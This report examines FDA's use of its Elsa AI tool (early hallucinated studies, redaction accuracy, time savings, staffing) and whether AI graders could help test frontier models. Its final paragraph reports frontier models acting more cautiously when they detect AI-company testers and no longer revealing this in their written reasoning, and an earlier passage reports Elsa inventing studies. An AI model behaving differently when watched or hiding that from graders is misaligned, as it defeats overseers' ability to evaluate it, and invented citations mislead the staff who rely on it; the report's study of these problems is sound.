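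In July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One of them said that staff couldn't rely on any answer they had no time to check. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Jeremy Walsh, FDA's head of AI at the time, acknowledged the problem.

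Those complaints are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because they concern the first version of Elsa, about a month after its release, and language models have become much more capable since. By May 2026 FDA had upgraded to Elsa 4.0, which can analyze data, search the web and run custom agents. FDA had also merged more than 40 separate data systems into one platform and begun connecting it to Elsa, so that staff no longer have to upload each document (FDA, 2026).

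At a conference that month, FDA officials said AI tools were 98% accurate at removing confidential business information from documents before release, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. How good that is depends on what FDA counted. If it counted passages, a release with 5,000 of them would contain about 100 mistakes. Some mistakes also matter more than others, since revealing a trade secret is much worse than hiding a harmless sentence.

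The possible time savings are more impressive. Officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for a review, and that AI was cutting this dramatically, though they gave no figure. If Elsa halved the time spent gathering information, each review would take 25% less time, and each employee could do a third more reviews. That would be enough to offset FDA's loss of 21% of its workforce. This is only an illustration, and it ignores the time staff spend checking Elsa's answers. Still, AI tools could be one reason FDA's pace of device reviews has held up.

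AI tools are less able to replace a reviewer's judgment, at least as FDA uses them. Steven Musser, a senior FDA food scientist, warned at the conference that an AI tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for which studies were better. The answers could also vary from one query to the next. The best models of late 2026 can discuss a study's weaknesses in detail, so his warning may apply more to FDA's tools than to AI in general. FDA has built a system, REN Bench, to check AI output against the agency's own data. If FDA published the scores, outsiders could see how much the error rate has fallen since 2025.

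FDA says that its experts verify everything Elsa produces. This takes people, and a tired reviewer with a long queue won't have time to double-check. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. The agency has also lost leaders who knew the tools best. Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, had both left by July, and it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency, according to Bilodeau.

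### Could AI tools test AI models?

Much of the work of testing a frontier model is tedious. IFP explains that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem, found the answer by trying everything, or failed because the question was flawed. Another model can do most of this reading. Staff at NIST's center already use AI to create test material and invent attacks, and the center has looked into using language models to score answers. For an office with a few dozen people, these tools may add more capacity than any realistic number of new hires.

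Someone still has to check whether an AI grader's scores are right. Suppose the grader rates 10,000 answers about growing viruses, and a virologist checks 100 of them and agrees with 97. The center would need a few days of the virologist's time instead of several months. But with a sample that small, the grader's true error rate could be as high as 8%, and the errors might all concern the most important step. The virologist would also have to check again when a new model produces a different kind of answer. AI could cut the number of virologists the government needs for this work from a dozen to one or two, which makes it more important to keep those one or two.

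An AI grader may also miss the same problems as the model it is grading, especially if both come from the same company. The model may also detect who is testing it. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce found that frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employees, though the effect was small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, so a grader that reads the reasoning would miss it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said of this problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." No contractor or auditor can sell the government a solution yet, and an agency needs its own researchers to recognize one when it appears.
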